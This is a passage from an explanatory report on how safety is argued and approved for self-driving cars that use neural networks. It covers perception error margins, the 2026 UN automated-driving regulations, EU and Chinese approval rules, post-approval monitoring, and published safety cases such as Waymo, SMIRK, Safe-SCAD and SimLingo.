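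The earlier 2 m/s error would break this contract. With a reported speed of 22 m/s, the layer would use 21 m/s and require 38.8 m, still less than the 40.4 m the car needs. A wider contract would cover the error but force the car to keep a longer distance all the time. No margin on distance or speed helps with a vehicle that perception has missed completely, so the contract needs a separate clause about missed objects.

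Developers can use recorded errors to choose the margin. In conformal prediction, the statistical method behind the bounds on the small racing car discussed earlier, they compare the perception system's estimates with accurate measurements and sort the errors by size. With 999 recordings, the next error has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 950th smallest, provided the next situation comes from the same conditions as the recordings.

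A 5% violation rate is far too high for a safety layer, because at 20 checks per second it means an average of one violation every second. A bound that fails once in a million checks would still fail about every 14 hours, and calibrating it would take about a million recordings. Most violations would be harmless, because an error matters only when the gap is already close to the limit and the car ahead brakes hard. But the errors may cluster in fog or low sun, when they are most dangerous.

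Topan and colleagues' illustrative targets for driverless cars include one camera error relevant to lane changes per 10,000 hours. At 30 mph, this is about 3.3 errors per million miles, close to the 3.77 injury crashes per million miles that human drivers have in the cities where Waymo operates. If most of the camera errors caused crashes, the target would be too weak, so the developer also has to show how many of them another sensor or the safety layer would catch.

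A car can also estimate how reliable its perception is while driving. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* cites PURSS, a version of RSS that accounts for uncertain perception. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, propose a confidence score for the object detector in a self-parking car. They trace hazards to measurable conditions such as fog, rain, light and speed, and connect these conditions in a Bayesian network. Live measurements then update the probability that the detector is working correctly.

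The car could use such a score to slow down in fog, but the score does not limit the error in any particular detection. The parking car's emergency brake responds only to obstacles that the detector has found, so a missed pedestrian does not trigger it. The conditions for trusting the detector also need checking. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used decision trees to learn some of them from simulated runs. In otherwise identical conditions, one of the rules excludes all speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another permits speeds above 56.64 km/h if the rain is not too heavy. Engineers would have to resolve such contradictions before a safety layer could use the rules to trigger a stop.

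## What published safety cases and approval rules accept

In many countries, an authority decides whether a carmaker's evidence is enough. In June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems, the hardware and software that together do all the driving. The rules require a safety case but let the manufacturer choose much of the evidence.

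### The United Nations rules

The forum adopted two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a second treaty, including the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of that second treaty then decides whether to bring all or part of the text into its own rules.

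*UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) gives the date of adoption as 24 June. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the rules were expected to take effect about a month later, but a notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027.

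Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the central principle. The system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. To show this, the manufacturer has to provide:

- a safety management system, meaning company procedures for controlling risk throughout the system's life, which auditors check
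- a safety case
- results from simulation, test tracks and public roads, with evidence that the test environments are credible
- monitoring and reports once the car is in use, supported by an onboard data recorder

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the UN rules prescribe no fixed test procedures and that an authority reviews the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that authorities may require demonstrations, audits or more tests. According to the meeting record reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the texts rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and in-service reports.

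The manufacturer also has to show that its tests cover the operational design domain. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes the relevant paragraphs. They require the manufacturer to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind its claim of reasonable coverage. Assessors then consider the virtual, track and road results together. Foretellix's conclusion that "miles driven is not evidence" goes too far, because road tests are one of the three kinds of testing that assessors consider.

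The number of tests needed for 100% coverage depends heavily on the metric. Suppose a domain has four conditions, such as fog and speed, each with ten levels. Ten tests can include every level of every condition, 100 can include every pair of levels from different conditions, and 10,000 can include every combination of all four.

Even the largest set leaves the strengths between its levels untested. In Ghalan's steering experiment, one network stayed within the limit in full fog but exceeded it at 41% strength. A proof over the whole range would cover these intermediate strengths, at least for the modelled fog.

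The UN rules do not appear to require formal proof. A manufacturer chooses the evidence for each claim, so it seems free to include a proof, and the assessor would have to decide how much weight to give it. A proof could not replace the physical tests, because the manufacturer must also show results from the track and the road.

The comparison with a careful human driver also leaves room for choice. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposal under which manufacturers explain how they apply the comparison, and no approach counts as better than the others. If a careful driver has half the average death rate, showing that a car does better than that driver takes 550 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million for an average driver.

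A guidance document is meant to make such decisions more consistent. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the draft of May 2026, which covers the structure of a safety case, the credibility of simulation, confirmatory tests and the thresholds for reporting incidents, but creates no new obligations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum may adopt it in March 2027, so the first applications could arrive before the guidance is final. A British paper of September 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them.

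### What regulators say about learned components

Gardner describes the UN rules as technology-neutral, so they apply to both hand-written planners and neural controllers. Two industry associations, CLEPA and OICA, submitted a paper, *ADS* (2025), to clarify a statement on the use of artificial intelligence that was apparently in the draft rules. Regulators have since begun to discuss whether end-to-end driving needs its own requirements.

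In October 2026, Japan proposed first identifying the problems, then discussing possible requirements, and only then drafting amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the Japanese paper, Japan credits end-to-end systems with responding flexibly to traffic and relying less on detailed maps, but is concerned that people cannot easily see how the model reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident. After the GoMentum track tests, engineers could trace failures to separate modules, which a single network may not have.

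Rules for software updates are also unsettled. Draft UN guidance from 2023, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, recommends that developers validate AI systems before deployment and that updates not significantly change a certified function unless certification resumes. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a management system for AI that covers data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. One aim is to avoid requiring a new approval for each model update.

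The Dutch approach would suit companies that release software often. But a company can follow a sound process and still release a network that has become worse in one situation, as happened when a Waymo update introduced a fault around school buses. Under the 2023 guidance, someone has to decide which changes are significant, and they can't determine that from the number of altered weights or an average crash rate. A UN working group plans to submit a reference document on AI in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

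### European and Chinese rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's own approval rules for driverless vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. It combines performance requirements and tests with documents from the manufacturer, and includes criteria for judging simulation results. The application form has an entry for verification methods and tools, where a manufacturer could describe a proof.

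The European regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The UN standard instead uses a careful driver as the comparison, so a car slightly safer than the average manual vehicle could satisfy the European rule and still fall short of the UN standard.

China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that China's standard, GB 44721:2026, covers Level 4 cars and Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. Manufacturers must carry out simulation, field tests and road tests, and a Level 3 car must monitor whether the driver is ready. The ministry's announcement does not list formal proof among the methods. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that China's representative told UN colleagues that the national rules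 build on the draft UN text and add more detailed provisions.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | China's GB 44721:2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Automated driving systems generally | Set areas, fixed routes and valet parking | Level 3 and Level 4, except automated parking |
| Tests | Simulation, track and road | Traffic scenarios, plus the manufacturer's own validation | Simulation, field and road |
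| After approval | Monitoring and reports | Reports of in-use data to authorities | Safety assurance throughout the product's life |
| Status in December 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | In force, with amendments of March 2026 | New types from July 2027, all types from July 2028 |

The 2022 scheme for European approvals limited each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts this limit first for valet parking. The car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its path. Testers place an object in up to eight kinds of position, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp.

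These rules are unusually specific because the task is narrow. A car travelling at 30 km/h that responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² stops within about 13 m, so far fewer situations matter than on a motorway. The Commission still left important values to the authority, which sets the pass and fail criteria, and to the manufacturer, which specifies the safety distance and the smallest road user that the system can detect.

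### Uncertainty after approval

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that European approval never resolves the uncertainty about how these vehicles will behave. He extends the sociologist Jenna Burrell's account of why algorithms are opaque to include behaviour that emerges only when a machine interacts with open physical surroundings. Laboratory inspection cannot fully reveal such behaviour.

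He identifies three ways the EU regulation responds. It confines automated driving to an operational design domain, tests the behaviour of the whole system instead of the mechanisms of its components, and relies more on road tests and monitoring after sale. He argues that together these changes remove the boundary between testing and deployment and make members of the public subjects of an experiment that continues after approval.

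Regulators recognize the same limits of testing, but respond by requiring other evidence as well. The European Commission's regulation cites the complexity of automated driving systems as the reason for requiring safety management and in-use data in addition to tests. Under the UN rules, reports of serious incidents feed back into the assessment of the system. The statistics support this approach, because requiring 275 million miles without a death before approval would prevent any car from being approved.

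Limiting the number of cars reduces the public's exposure to risk but also slows data collection. If 1,500 cars of one type each drove 50,000 miles a year, roughly what a Waymo car drives, they would cover 75 million miles in a year. Human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about 283 injury crashes over that distance, so a much more dangerous car would soon be easy to detect. But a year without a death would rule out only death rates above 4 per 100 million miles, nearly four times the human rate. An authority that lifted the limit then still would not know whether the car caused fewer deaths than human drivers.

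Eriksson is therefore right that approval leaves the uncertainty unresolved, though longer trials beforehand could not have resolved it either. After approval, the risk to the public depends on the size of the fleet and how quickly operators and authorities respond to problems. Waymo's reports showed that its cars had entered closed lanes, but its first update did not fix the problem. Monitoring also does not answer the objection that pedestrians and other drivers never agreed to take part.

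Regulators hope to use indicators that reveal danger before it leads to crashes. The European Commission presented research on such indicators in October 2026, using data from human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that following distance scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, which means it ranks a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

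These indicators may not work well for a neural controller, whose mistakes can differ from a human driver's. A car that enters a closed lane may have nothing near it, so both indicators would look normal. To detect this error, the operator would have to anticipate it and add a separate indicator for closed lanes.

### Which evidence supports the learned part

Few safety cases for learned driving functions are public, and some of those cover networks that do not drive the vehicle. Waymo has published its method and its criteria for approving software, but not a safety case with all the evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (Borg et al., 2023) presents a full safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency-braking system. The case follows AMLAS, a method from University of York researchers for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe.

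The University of York's *Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving* describes Safe-SCAD, a project on driver attention that was also based at York. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) worked on SimLingo, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that drives using images and written instructions.

| Example | What the network does | Proof | Simulation | Physical trials |
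|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Plans the car's path | No central role in the published method | Yes | Yes, including driverless service |
| SMIRK | Recognises pedestrians | No | Yes | No |
| AMLAS | Depends on the component | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Safe-SCAD | Predicts a driver's response time | Yes | No results in York's description | No results in York's description |
| SimLingo patterns | Drives | None described | The claim applies inside a simulator | None described |

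#### Waymo

Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) takes the absence of unreasonable risk as its main claim. It sorts hazards by whether they arise from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour or the running of the service. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) sets out criteria for approving a new software release and presents them as independent of any particular technology or architecture.

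The same criteria could therefore apply to a hand-written planner. The evidence for the network is mainly how the complete car behaves in simulation and on the road. For collision avoidance, Waymo compares its software with a modelled human driver who is never impaired and always watches the developing conflict. This makes "competent and careful" concrete, though Waymo itself chose the model.

People at the company still have to weigh the criteria against one another. A new release might reduce predicted collisions but enter closed lanes more often. They can't use a formula to decide whether to approve it unless someone first decides how serious each kind of failure is.

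#### SMIRK and AMLAS

In SMIRK, radar finds an object on a collision course, and a neural network then classifies it from the camera image as a pedestrian or not. A separate check rejects images that differ too much from the training data. Conventional code decides whether to brake, so SMIRK does not contain a neural controller.

The case covers a deliberately small operational design domain. The whole system runs in a simulator, where the developers also generated the training and test images. Good test results therefore support a claim about rendered pedestrians, and a real car would need new evidence about its camera. The developers had to judge how many missed pedestrians and false alarms were tolerable.

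AMLAS has six stages, from defining the component's role through requirements, data, training and verification to deployment. Its verification stage accepts tests, formal proofs or both. The method starts from the safety requirements assigned to the learned component. For SMIRK, this reduces the problem to recognising pedestrians. In an end-to-end driver, one network must meet nearly all the requirements of safe driving, so this first step narrows the problem very little.

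#### Safe-SCAD

The network in Safe-SCAD predicts how quickly the driver of a Level 3 car would respond to a request to take over. It bases the prediction on measurements of the driver's body and the state of the car. A conventional controller then decides whether to alert the driver with lights, sounds or vibration.

The project verified the network both during development and in operation. During development, it measured how uncertain the network's predictions are, and engineers generated a controller that accounts for this uncertainty. In operation, a further check gives each prediction a level of trust, and the controller acts cautiously when trust is low.

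Suppose, using invented numbers, that the network judges 1,000 drivers to be attentive. Of these predictions, 900 pass the check and 18 of them are wrong, while 100 fail the check and 20 of them are wrong. A controller that trusts every prediction leaves 38 distracted drivers without an alert. One that alerts the 100 drivers whose predictions failed the check leaves 18, but it also gives 80 unnecessary alerts. Engineers have to judge whether this trade-off is worthwhile, since drivers may start to ignore alerts.

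Safe-SCAD comes closest to what a neural driving controller would need, a combination of formal methods for conventional software and for neural networks. But its network monitors the driver, and its controller chooses from only a few actions. The proof about the controller also depends on error rates measured in data, so it holds only if future drivers resemble those in the data.

#### The SimLingo patterns

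SimLingo drives using a single camera. Yu and colleagues began with a conventional hazard analysis. They listed five functions, such as reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing, then worked out what could happen in each situation if a function failed. They added "safe events", which describe the expected result when the car follows a safe instruction.

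They used this analysis to build two reusable argument patterns. One is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for arguing that it accepts suitable ones. To use a pattern, an engineer fills in the placeholders with details of a particular system, divides each claim into smaller ones by driving situation, and looks for evidence in the system's documents. The pattern contains no evidence itself, but it helps the engineer notice what is missing.

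Whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the scene. "Reverse" is safe on an empty drive but dangerous when a child is behind the car. If the network fails to detect the child, it may accept the instruction even though it rejects every instruction it classifies as dangerous. The argument therefore depends on accurate perception and on people correctly labelling each combination of instruction and scene. A safety layer could remove some of this dependence by checking that the path is clear before the car reverses, whatever the reason.

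Yu and colleagues' main claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but the stated context is the CARLA simulator. They justify the goal of accepting safe instructions partly by the need to avoid penalty points on CARLA's driving benchmark. Such scores can hide serious weaknesses, as they did for BridgeDrive. Yu and colleagues call their work an initial approach and plan to extend it to ambiguous or hostile instructions and to conflicts between the model's visual and text inputs.

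#### Commercial end-to-end drivers

As of early December 2026, no one, including Tesla, Wayve and NVIDIA, appears to have published a complete safety case for a commercial end-to-end driver, with a full argument and the evidence for each claim. Under the UN rules, the approval authority will review the manufacturer's safety case, but outside researchers will be able to examine its evidence about the network only if someone publishes it.
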